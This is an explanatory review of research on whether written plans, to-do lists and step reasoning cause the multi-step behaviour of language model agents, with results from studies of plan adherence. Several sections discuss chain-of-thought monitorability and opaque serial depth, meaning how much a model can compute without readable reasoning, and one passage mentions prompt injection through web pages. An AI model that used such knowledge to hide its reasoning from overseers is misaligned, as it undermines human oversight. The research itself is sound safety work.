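# Do written plans drive the multi-step behaviour of language model agents?

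## What a written plan is in a language model agent, and what it would mean for it to cause behaviour

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model reads a description of the task, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again. People use agents to repair software, search the web and operate websites. On a long task the agent often writes a plan, either before it starts or along the way. The plan may be a numbered list, a set of checkboxes or a design document of several pages. If the agent then takes roughly the steps in the plan, the plan may have caused it to do so. But the model might also have taken the same steps without a plan, in which case the plan is a by-product that happens to match them.

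Whether a written plan causes an agent's behaviour matters to anyone who relies on the plan. Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has a plan mode in which the agent asks the user questions and writes an implementation plan for review before it writes any code. GitHub (2026) recommends this mode for catching misunderstandings early and staying in control of complex tasks. Reviewing the plan gives the user that control only if the plan's content affects what the agent does next.

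### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working directory, and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command that prints a file. If it returns a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one user request. It stops when the model returns a message without a tool request.

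A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every thought, action and observation in order.

The model keeps no memory of a run from one call to the next. Bolin notes that Codex deliberately makes every request stateless, so the software has to send the history again each time. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) makes the same point about language models in general ("each call to an LLM is independent") and restores the history to the prompt at every step. Providers cache the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, which saves work but adds no information. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, carry habits from call to call, including habits about how to fix a bug, but they hold no record of the run in progress.

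A plan written at step 1 can therefore affect step 40 in only two ways. Either the text of the plan is still in the context at step 40 and the model reads it again, or the plan has already shaped something else that the model can still find, such as a test file on disk, an edit to the code, or a remark in the model's reasoning at step 12. The intention isn't stored anywhere else. However, the model can form the same intention afresh at each call, because the same weights read the same bug report. From the outside, this looks exactly like an agent following its plan.

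Contexts also fill up. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the software compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. One of those items, which Bolin describes as preserving the model's latent understanding of the conversation, is encrypted, so a user cannot tell whether the wording of a plan has survived compaction just by reading the list.

### ReAct and plan-then-execute designs

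*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the early and most widely copied forms of the loop, using PaLM-540B, a Google model of that time. At each step, the agent has a context c, made up of the observations and actions so far, and takes action a with probability π(a | c), where π is the agent's policy. *ReAct* also lets the agent produce thoughts, which are pieces of text that are added to the context without changing the environment. The next action then depends on the old context plus the thought. Because the action depends only on c, a plan can influence it only by being part of c or by having influenced the earlier actions and observations that c records.

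Some ReAct thoughts split a goal into sub-goals, while others tracked progress, extracted a fact from a search result, or changed the approach after a failure. In question answering, Yao and colleagues put a thought before every action. In household games and online shopping, where a run may involve many actions, they let the model select where to write occasional thoughts. So a ReAct thought may be a plan for the next ten steps or a comment on the next one.

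*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a plan-then-execute design as having two parts, a planner that writes the whole plan at the start and an executor that carries it out one step at a time. Part of the design's appeal is security. If the agent reads a web page containing hostile instructions at step 3, those instructions cannot add steps to the plan, because the plan was complete before the agent opened the page. They can still corrupt the data that passes between steps.

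The executor can be a smaller model, a full ReAct agent, or ordinary code that turns each step into a function call. If it is ordinary code, the plan trivially causes the actions, because the program cannot do anything else. If it is a model, whether the plan causes the actions depends on how much the plan leaves open. The planner's instructions in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) require a plan that leaves the executor "ZERO judgment calls". *Plan-and-Act* (2025) treats the plan as a road map that gives the executor some flexibility, although a step like "Navigate to the 'Contributors' section" leaves it little to do except find the right thing to click.

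Many agents are at the loose end of this range, where the plan is in the context but the agent runs an ordinary ReAct loop and nothing forces it to follow the plan. Plans and actions often differ in this arrangement. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) found that they did in most runs on three of its four benchmarks. This is also the arrangement in which it makes sense to ask what effect, if any, the plan has on behaviour.

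### Instructed plans, self-written plans, to-do lists and step reasoning

From here on, "written plan" means text that sets out several future steps and stays in the context while the agent acts. This definition covers several quite different kinds of text.

An instructed plan comes from the user or from the software around the model. SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair bugs in code repositories, has one in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) divides this plan into four phases: navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a failing test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The developers wrote the same text for every bug, without having seen the bug at hand. Liu and colleagues call the plan "only advisory" because nothing in the software enforces it.

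A self-written plan is one the agent writes, usually after reading the task and perhaps some of the code. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes an elaborate example, in which Codex writes a design document to a file and revises it while working, ticking off progress and recording each decision with its reason. The document has to be complete enough for a "stateless agent" with no memory of earlier plans to continue from the file and the current code. OpenAI reports that very similar instructions have let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. This plan is not entirely the agent's own, because the user's instructions prescribe its sections and the rules for revising it. In Copilot's plan mode, the agent drafts the plan, but once the user approves it, it is close to an order from the user.

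To-do lists are short self-written plans that the agent updates through tool calls. In Anthropic's *Todo Lists*, the documentation for its agent software, each item moves from pending to in progress to completed, and the software creates a list for tasks that need three or more distinct actions. Codex has a similar tool called update_plan. Some developers who build on such tools say the tools themselves do almost nothing. According to a comment in the source code of a published offshoot of Codex, hosted on docs.rs, the function behind update_plan "doesn't do anything useful" beyond giving the model a structured way to record its plan for other software to display. LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, calls the to-do tool in Anthropic's Claude Code "basically a no-op", an operation without effect, but in the same passage credits it with keeping the agent on track.

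Both remarks can be right, because the tool changes nothing in the repository, but the call that updates the list adds text to the model's context. Kilo Code, another coding agent, also repeats the current tasks in the headers of later messages. The newer task tools that Anthropic now uses by default include one that lets the model read the list again.

*The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal site, says that the model also uses the stored plan after compaction to see which steps it has finished, so that it does not repeat them. It reports that OpenAI switched `update_plan` off by default on 31 August 2026, and that when users also tracked tasks in outside systems such as Jira, the model would update one list and neglect the other. According to Vaughan, switching the tool off also removes planning guidance from six places in the prompts, so a comparison of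 Codex with and without the tool would measure the effect of that guidance as well as the effect of the list.

Step reasoning, which most of the literature calls chain of thought, is the text a model writes just before a single action or answer. It may mention later steps, but it is mainly about the next one. Codex sends the reasoning back to the model with the next request, partly as a readable summary and partly encrypted, so an outside experimenter can rewrite a plan file much more easily than the reasoning.

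A finding about one of these texts may not hold for another, because the texts differ in how close they are to the action and in what information they contain. Step reasoning comes directly before the action it concerns, while an instructed plan may be separated from the action by forty steps of error messages and file contents. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan's influence may fade as this material builds up. This is less of a problem for a to-do list that the software keeps repeating. Removing a self-written plan may also remove something the agent has worked out about the particular bug, which cannot happen with an instructed plan that is identical for every bug.

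Who wrote a plan matters most when we ask whether the plan causes behaviour. When a model writes its own plan, whatever inclined it to include a step may also incline it to take that step later, so we should expect its actions to match the plan whether or not the plan influences them. When a developer writes one plan for all bugs, the plan doesn't come from the model's inclinations on the particular task. The model's actions can still match the plan without being influenced by it, though, if training has already given the model the habit of working in the order the developer recommends.

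### Three causal pictures of one bug fix

Suppose a function for reading dates crashes on 29 February, and a user gives the bug report to an agent. The agent writes a plan: open the date module, write a failing test, edit the function, and run the test again. It then carries out these steps in order. At least three explanations fit this trajectory.

In one case, the plan causes the actions. After opening the module, the agent reads in its context that the next item is to write a failing test, and it writes the test for that reason. If the plan had not included that line, the agent would have gone straight to the edit.

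In another, the task causes both the plan and the actions. The bug report gives an exact input that triggers the crash. To a model trained on a lot of bug fixing, this suggests a test, both when it writes the plan and when it has the module open. The model would therefore write the test even if the line about it were deleted from the plan. "Task" here means the bug report, everything else in the context apart from the plan, and the habits in the model's weights.

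On the remaining account, the plan causes some actions and merely accompanies others. The agent has to open the date module to find the function, and edit the function to fix it, whether or not it has a plan. But many agents would skip writing the failing test, and this agent wrote one because the plan listed it.

A plan is load-bearing if changing its content changes what the agent does later. It is descriptive if it matches the later behaviour but the agent would have behaved the same way with the plan altered or removed. In the mixed account, one line of a plan is load-bearing and the others are descriptive. This is probably the sensible starting assumption for a real trajectory, since almost any plan contains steps that the task requires anyway. Asking whether the whole plan causes the behaviour is therefore often too coarse, and one has to ask about particular steps.

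### Seeing a plan and setting a plan

The usual notation for this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(action | plan) is the probability of the action among runs in which the agent writes the plan itself. P(action | do(plan)) is the probability of the action when someone inserts the plan, regardless of what the agent would have written.

Some invented numbers show how much the two can differ. Suppose half of all bugs are hard and half are easy. On hard bugs, the agent's plan includes a failing test 90% of the time, and the agent actually writes such a test 80% of the time. On easy bugs, the figures are 10% and 20%. Assume the plan has no influence, so that within each group the agent writes the test equally often whatever its plan contains. Across all runs, 90% of the plans that include the test are for hard bugs, so the agent writes the test in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of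 the runs with those plans. It writes the test in only 26% of the runs whose plan leaves it out. An observer would see a gap of 48 percentage points and might well conclude that the plans influenced the agent. But if an experimenter added the test to every plan, or removed it from every plan, the agent would write it in 50% of runs either way, the average over hard and easy bugs, so the plan's causal effect is zero.

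Plan adherence is the degree to which an agent's actions match the steps of its plan. It is an observational measure, and high adherence is compatible with all three accounts of the date bug.

The do() notation also lets us define what people might mean when they say that an agent "needs" its plan. A plan is necessary for an action if the action does not occur without it, so that P(action | do(no plan)) is close to zero. It is sufficient if putting it in the context brings the action about, so that P(action | do(plan)) is close to one. Sufficiency is interesting only for an action that the agent would otherwise tend to leave out. A plan can easily meet one condition without the other. For example, a plan that lists a failing test may reliably lead the agent to write the test, yet be unnecessary because a one-line request from the user would have worked as well. Or the plan may be necessary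 but not sufficient, because the agent never writes such a test unprompted and still leaves it out half the time when the plan lists it. Most real effects will fall between these extremes, and the difference between the two probabilities is then more informative than either term.

A further distinction concerns where the intervention takes place. Take the instruction "plan before you act". Its total effect on some action is

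P(action | do(instruction)) − P(action | do(no instruction)).

Part of this runs through the text of the plan, but other parts need not. To write a plan, the agent may first read several files that it would otherwise have ignored, and their contents stay in its context. The instruction may also make the model more careful in general. To isolate the effect through the plan, the experimenter has to keep the instruction and everything that the agent has read, and alter only the plan:

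P(action | do(instruction and plan)) − P(action | do(instruction and no plan)).

The experimenter can replace the plan with a different one instead of deleting it, which keeps a text of similar length and form in the same position. Replacement tests whether the agent follows the plan's content, whereas deletion shows only what happens without any plan. An agent might do worse without a plan even though it ignores the plan's content, if the benefit came from pausing to write one.

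The timing of a deletion also matters. If an experimenter deletes the plan at step 20 and the agent carries on as before, the plan may have described the work without causing it, or it may have led the agent to write the failing test at step 8, after which the test file and its error message may have been enough to keep the work on course. Deleting the plan at step 20 removes only the influence that comes from rereading it. To detect influence that has already passed into files and earlier text, the experimenter has to change the plan before the agent first acts on it.

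### Whether the task succeeds and which route the agent takes

"Action" in these formulas can mean either of two outcomes, which reports on agents often conflate. One is whether the task succeeds, for example whether the repaired code passes the project's tests. The other is the route the agent takes, including which files it opens, whether it reproduces the bug, and in what order it works. Liu and colleagues separately score how well each trajectory complies with the plan and whether the agent resolved the bug. One reason they give for looking at the route is that a model may have met the benchmark's bugs in its training data, so it could go straight to the correct edit, skip reproduction and validation, and still pass. Oota and colleagues similarly object that evaluations recording only final success cannot distinguish a deliberate plan from memorisation, a roundabout route or luck.

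A plan can affect how an agent works without affecting whether it succeeds, and vice versa. In the date example, an agent that tests first and an agent that edits first may arrive at the same correct line of code. An experiment that removed the plan and counted only successes would then find no effect, even though the plan had changed how the agent worked. Suppose instead that the plan includes a note that the leap-year check is in a helper file. The agent navigates, reproduces, patches and validates with or without that note, so a record of phases looks the same, but only the agent with the note patches the right file.

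Which outcome matters depends on why someone cares about the plan. A developer who wants more bugs fixed can look at the success rate. A user who approved a plan because it left the production database alone also cares which steps the agent takes, since it could use the database and still pass the tests.

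## Arguments for and against the need for a stated plan in extended action

Many AI safety researchers think that a language model must write down some of its reasoning to complete a hard task. If they are right, some of the text an agent produces must affect what it does, and the plan is an obvious candidate. Older work in anthropology and robotics suggests instead that people and machines can complete long, orderly tasks mostly by responding to their immediate situation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because working out what to do is different from holding on to a decision already made.

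### The working-memory argument

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give the best-known version of the argument that a stated plan is necessary. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the model passes information up the stack, and each layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Information never passes back down, so a result computed at the top can re-enter at the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Any chain of dependent steps that is too long for the stack therefore has to go through written text at some point, and the text acts as working memory. Predicting the output of a long-running program is a typical example, since each step needs the result of the one before.

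Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model may write a plan for an easy task out of habit, and the argument does not apply to that plan. They say it is unclear how much of the reasoning that people have found informative so far comes from necessity rather than propensity. The argument also does not guarantee that the written text contains all the relevant reasoning, or that a human reader can understand it.

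This argument has a further limitation when applied to agents, because an agent's actions are also text and go back into its context along with their results. Over forty steps, an agent can carry out a long chain of computation through commands and their output without writing a sentence about the future. The argument shows that the agent must write something, but a sequence of actions might be enough.

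### What the formal results prove

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theory behind the argument, which compares transformers with circuits, or networks of simple logic gates. A transformer that answers immediately, with numerical precision that grows as the logarithm of the input length n, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The transformer stays within TC⁰ if it first writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n, but with a number polynomial in n, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in PTIME, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

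Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the input lets a model simulate any finite-state machine, which they take to be beyond a model that answers without intermediate tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the depth of the network limits the number of serial steps a model can perform without intermediate tokens, and that generating T tokens raises this limit to T. Much of this depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, which most complexity theorists believe.

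To prove that a transformer can imitate a general computer, theorists have it write about one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state and the movement of its read/write head along a tape. To find the symbol at the head's current position, the model adds up the past head movements, looks for the last time the head was in the same place, and reads off the symbol written then. The text records steps already taken and includes no plan for later ones, so the theorems establish the value of a scratchpad but don't address the value of a plan.

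Small experiments are consistent with this view. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that, on two synthetic tasks, the tokens written by a small model mainly stored intermediate values, as variables do in a program. Even meaningless tokens can help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), models that produced a row of dots before answering did as well on certain tasks as models that reasoned in steps, because the layers above each dot still did useful computation. Dots do not let a transformer solve problems outside the complexity class TC⁰, so they cannot replace step-by-step reasoning in general. But the result suggests that deleting a plan could hurt an agent even if it ignores the plan's content, because the deletion also removes the computation done above the plan's tokens.

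Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate upper limits on a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through a step that people can read. Counting elementary operations such as one addition or one multiplication, they find a limit of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. A single layer uses many operations, so these figures are not counts of separate thoughts. The limit grows in proportion to the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the length of the text. They also note that low-depth circuits cannot in general solve certain problems if the usual conjectures hold, including planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of sequential choice.

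Serial depth has not changed much as models have improved. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that it has grown slowly across open-weight models, and quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A design that feeds internal states back into the model in place of words would be an exception. Such a model could do far more serial computation without writing anything down, which would weaken the argument that a stated plan is necessary.

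### How far models get with nothing written

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, but real models reach their limits much earlier. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this with star graphs, which have several branches of equal length leading from a central node. The model reads a list of the links and the name of the node at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first node on the way there from the centre. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model must trace the whole of the right one before it can answer.

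With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved branches five steps long without examples and seven steps long with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B solved five-step branches after training on the task. Xu and colleagues used a lenient criterion, counting a length as solved if the model did detectably better than guessing on at least one number of branches. When they instead trained models to write out the path backwards from the target, the models solved twenty-step branches, the longest tried, after 20 training updates.

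This is good evidence that written reasoning extends what models can do, but it does not show that the architecture has a hard limit. GPT-4o trained on shorter branches scored above chance on eight-step ones, although training directly on six-step branches had failed. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything down, when their training mixed easy and hard cases. In *The Depth Ceiling*, the main obstacle seems to be discovering the method when the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. Xu and colleagues think the limit is unlikely to vanish suddenly in stronger models, but the strongest model they tested was GPT-5.4.

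Results are similar for questions that chain facts together. An example from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall the age, then use it to recall the element. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so progress is not steady. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained on invented facts could not combine two of them without writing out the steps, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

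The implications for an agent depend on how hard its individual decisions are. Choosing to rerun a test after an edit probably takes one or two inferences, which a model can make without writing any reasoning. Tracing a crash through a dozen function calls probably takes more than such a model can manage, unless it opens the files one by one and uses each to decide where to look next. Even a hard decision requires step reasoning only when the agent makes it. None of these measurements shows that an agent needs a written plan that stays in its context and guides its actions forty steps later.

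### Acting without a plan

The star graph is hard because the model must answer before it moves. If it could walk the graph, it could follow a branch to the end, come back if it found the wrong node, and try another. With three branches of twenty nodes each, this takes at most 100 moves. None of them requires looking ahead, as long as the agent can tell which branches it has already tried, which it could do from its history or from marks on the graph.

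Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, made the classic case against giving plans too large a role in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She watched newcomers use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had assumed that anyone making two-sided copies was following a particular plan, so the system treated everything the user did as a step in that plan. When people did something for another reason, the system gave them help that didn't fit. Suchman compared this with a canoeist about to run some rapids, who may plan a route from the bank but has to respond to the current once in the water. She saw the plan as a resource that puts the canoeist in a good position to use their paddling skills, but does not determine the strokes.

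Philip Agre and David Chapman, two AI researchers, developed a similar view in *What Are Plans For?* (1990). They contrasted plans as programs, which an executor carries out mechanically, with plans as communication, which are more like directions from a friend. Someone following directions has to work out what "turn left after the church" means when they get there, and can ignore it if the road is closed. Their earlier program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It made no plans and chose each move from the current state of the board.

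Most language model agents fit the communication view fairly well, since the model interprets the plan as text alongside everything else. They also have an advantage over Pengi, because the files they work on record their progress. In the earlier example of the crash on 29 February, suppose the repository contains a failing test for that date and an unchanged date function. A model that has never seen the plan can tell that it should edit the function next, and the test result then shows whether the edit worked. In this case, the repository holds the record of progress that one might have credited to the plan.

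### Bratman on what plans settle

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people plan, rather than just respond to the situation, because they have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later and with what others do. A plan settles a question in advance, so that later reasoning can take the answer as given. It rules out conflicting options and raises narrower questions about means. Plans are normally incomplete, but they are somewhat stable, because people don't reopen a settled question without a reason.

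Suppose the agent decides to fix the date bug in a shared helper function rather than in each of the six places that call it. That choice rules out patching the callers, and it means the agent must find out which tests cover the helper. If the agent reconsidered the choice at every step, it might patch the helper and two of the callers, leaving the code inconsistent even though each edit looked reasonable by itself.

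This reply is consistent with Suchman's canoeist example, because a plan can set which side of the river to take without setting each stroke. Its point about saving time on deliberation matters less for a language model agent that runs its model afresh at every step. Its point about coordination may matter more, because a decision that leaves no trace in the context or the files cannot affect the next call.

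### When a written plan should matter

A written plan can improve an agent's next action in two ways. It can supply information that the agent could not otherwise read or look up at that step, or it can save the model from working something out again from the information it has. If the information available without the plan already determines the best action, and the model can easily work out what that action is, deleting the plan should make no difference.

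A written plan is more useful when it records early information that is no longer in the agent's context. Earlier observations normally stay in context, however. If an error message from step 2 is still there at step 40, a plan that restates it adds no new information, though it may make the message easier to find among hundreds of pages of output. The plan becomes much more important once the software has compacted the history and dropped the original message.

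A stated plan can also help when an agent must choose between equally good options and make the same choice across several steps. Suppose five files must all store times in either UTC or local time. If the agent chose afresh for each file, with even odds and no record of its earlier choices, all five would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. A line in the plan saying "use UTC everywhere" would fix this. So would reading the first finished file before starting the second. The plan matters most for decisions that must be consistent but are not yet recorded anywhere else the agent is likely to look.

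Long delays make both problems worse. An agent may need to copy a database at step 3 because a migration at step 60 will destroy the original. Nothing looks wrong at step 3 if the agent skips the copy, so it has to think of the migration at that point. A longer delay between a decision and its use also makes it more likely that compaction or a mass of newer text will come between them.

Two mazes show the difference. In the first, every observation includes a full map with the agent's position marked. If someone deletes the agent's route at step 20, the agent can read the map and find a route from its current position. In a large maze this may take a lot of step reasoning, and the agent may have to repeat it at every move, which is wasteful but possible. Even two equally short routes cause no problem, because once the agent has made a few moves along one, that route is shorter.

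In the other maze, the agent sees only the room it is in. A sign in the first room says which of two doors at the far end is safe. If the agent wrote nothing down and the first observation is no longer in its context, it has a 50% chance of choosing the safe door. A plan ending in "take the left door" solves the problem, but so does a note saying "the left door is safe". Success here therefore shows that the agent needs memory, but not that it needs a plan. The choice of UTC is a better test of planning because there is no fact to note down before the first edit, so the agent has to remember the decision itself.

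### Is step-by-step reasoning a kind of planning?

If reasoning just before each action can include looking ahead, a separate plan has less to add. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that it cannot do this job, since step-by-step reasoning and planning are different things. They model a reasoning agent as one that picks whichever action has the highest immediate score:

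π(s) = argmax over a of r(s, a, T(s, a)),

where s is the current state, T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, and r is a score for that one step. A planning agent instead simulates several steps ahead and judges the first action by how the whole sequence turns out.

Wang and colleagues compared a greedy agent with FLARE, their planning method, on questions that require following a chain of links through a database of facts. They included traps, which are links that score well immediately but lead nowhere useful. The greedy agent chose a trap as its first move 55.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for FLARE. After a first error, the greedy agent recovered in 5.4% of cases and FLARE in 29.7%. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the methods performed equally well. So early mistakes caused most of the harm to performance, and looking ahead prevented many of them.

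The broader claim depends on how step reasoning is defined. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent relying on one-step scores can do arbitrarily badly. For any score that prefers action a to action b, they construct an environment in which a is a dead end. The proof holds for greedy agents, but a model's step reasoning can consider more than the immediate merits of an action. For example, Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path from the target, and the text these models wrote just before a single choice covered twenty steps ahead.

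Wang and colleagues' own results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, support the same conclusion. A ReAct agent succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE succeeded on 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% with no separate planner. Wang and colleagues classify this model as having partial lookahead, which concedes that reasoning can include some planning once training rewards it.

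FLARE simulates possible futures, commits only to the next action, and then starts again from the new state. It also isn't a written plan in the sense used here, because the agent has no lasting list of future steps to follow. A more conventional tree search that committed to its whole sequence of actions reached 73.5%, about four points below FLARE. The two methods may differ in other respects, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that an agent does better by keeping its original plan. Keeping the plan may not help in ALFWorld because the agent can usually see what its last action did and choose again.

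## Observing whether agents do what their plans say

The simplest way to study a plan is to have an agent write one, let it work, and then compare its actions with the plan. This shows how much agreement there is to explain, but not whether the plan caused any of it.

### Scoring a run against its plan

Oota and colleagues made this comparison with three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 500 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 204 website tasks from WebArena and 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

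Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, a plain ReAct agent received the task without a plan. In the second, a Plan+ReAct agent chose a planning style and wrote a plan, which stayed in its context during the same ReAct loop, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. In the third, which Oota and colleagues call Planning-as-Routing, a program built for the chosen style controlled the order of work, for instance by giving the model one step at a time. The models could reason before each action in every condition, but by default the software did not pass that reasoning on to the next step. In the Plan+ReAct runs, a stated intention could therefore persist mainly in the plan.

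A rule-based program scored the Plan+ReAct trajectories. It dropped any line of the plan that did not call for an action, then tried to match each remaining line to an action with the same purpose and target. A trajectory counted as preserving its plan only if every remaining line had a match and the matches came in the plan's order. Extra actions in between were allowed. For example, if the plan is to go to the countertop, take the mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine, an agent still passes if it visits two countertops before finding the mug, but fails if it does everything except clean the mug.

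To check the program, two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories. They agreed on 71, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program's kappa with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34. So the program agrees with each person about as well as they agree with each other, but people often disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan.

### How often plans survive

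This table gives the percentage of Plan+ReAct trajectories that preserved their plans, first overall and then by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0* | 0* |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 24 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0* |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 22 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
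| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 45 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 36 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 28 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0* |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 24 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 68 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 42 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
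| WebArena | Gemma | 61 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 | 33 |

*Very few plans of this length.

Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench is well below the 22% to 45% that the paper's abstract gives for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench together. The paper is also inconsistent about WebArena. Its text gives 66% to 69% for plans averaging under four steps, but its table gives 42% to 68% for plans averaging five to seven.

Preservation falls steeply with plan length in nearly every row, partly because one missed line is enough for a run to fail. If an agent carries out each line 92% of the time, independently of the others, it will preserve 78% of three-step plans but 47% of nine-step plans. DeepSeek's results on WebArena look much like this, so it may follow each line about as reliably in long plans as in short ones. Gemma's results on ALFWorld don't fit a constant rate. If lines are again treated as independent, its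 rate per line drops from about 97% in the shortest plans to about 63% in plans of six or seven steps.

Long plans also tend to differ in style. Gemma's "sequential" plans on ALFWorld, which are simple lists, averaged 4.3 steps and survived 49% of the time. Its "hierarchical" plans, which break goals into sub-goals and sub-goals into actions, averaged 10 steps and survived less than 1% of the time. Either length or structure could explain the lower survival rate, and the tasks that prompted the longer plans may also have been harder.

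The scoring also penalises things that the plans allow. Oota and colleagues define a sequential plan as one whose remaining steps the agent may revise after each observation, and DeepSeek chose this style for most ALFWorld tasks. Yet the program compares the trajectory with the original steps. An agent that planned to look on the countertop, but saw the mug on a table and took it from there, would count as breaking its plan. "Search" plans list alternatives, such as looking for the tomato in the fridge or on the countertop. Almost no search plans count as preserved, probably in part because a sensible agent drops the other alternatives once one has worked.

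### What enforcing the plan adds

The paper's main claim is that enforcement raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. Each comparison is between Plan+ReAct and the best of four enforced styles on that benchmark.

| Arrangement | ALFWorld (%) | SWE-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| Plan+ReAct | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| ReAct without a plan, three attempts, a judge picks one | 52.6 | 41.0 |
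| ReAct without a plan, any of three attempts succeeds | 60.0 | 51.3 |
| Enforced: one fixed plan, run in order | 55.6 | 37.2 |
| Enforced: sequential, with revisions | 63.3 | 39.5 |
| Enforced: hierarchical | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| Enforced: search | 91.8 | 40.0 |
| Enforced: the model chooses the style | 72.1 | 41.5 |

The 92% on ALFWorld comes from the search style. The model writes several short candidate plans, 3.3 on average, and the software tries each one in a freshly reset environment. Given a second prompt, the model then judges the attempts without access to the correct outcome and picks the best. The search agent therefore gets about three tries per task, compared with one for Plan+ReAct.

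Oota and colleagues tested how much extra attempts mattered by giving the agent without a plan three tries and the same judge, which raised its success rate from 44.0% to 52.6%. A perfect judge would have raised it only to 60.0%. Extra attempts therefore explain some, but not most, of the gain on ALFWorld.

The rest may have come from the plans making the search attempts differ, rather than from the agent sticking to a plan. Each attempt's prompt includes the candidate plan as a "HINT" that the agent should ignore if it does not match what the task needs. ALFWorld does not reveal where objects are until the agent looks, so three attempts without plans may all search the same cupboards. With plans, the model is prompted for candidates that differ meaningfully, for example in the object's expected location. If this explanation is right, the content of the plans did influence behaviour, but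 mainly by adding variety across attempts.

The fixed-plan setup enforces the plan most strictly, since the software runs the steps in order and never revises them, although the prompt allows the model to ignore a step that doesn't fit. It beat Plan+ReAct by 7.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.2 on SWE-bench, where it did slightly worse than no plan. Gemma gained far more on ALFWorld, going from 15% with Plan+ReAct to 52% with a fixed plan. It had succeeded only 11% of the time without a plan, so it may have needed help to work through the task in an organised way.

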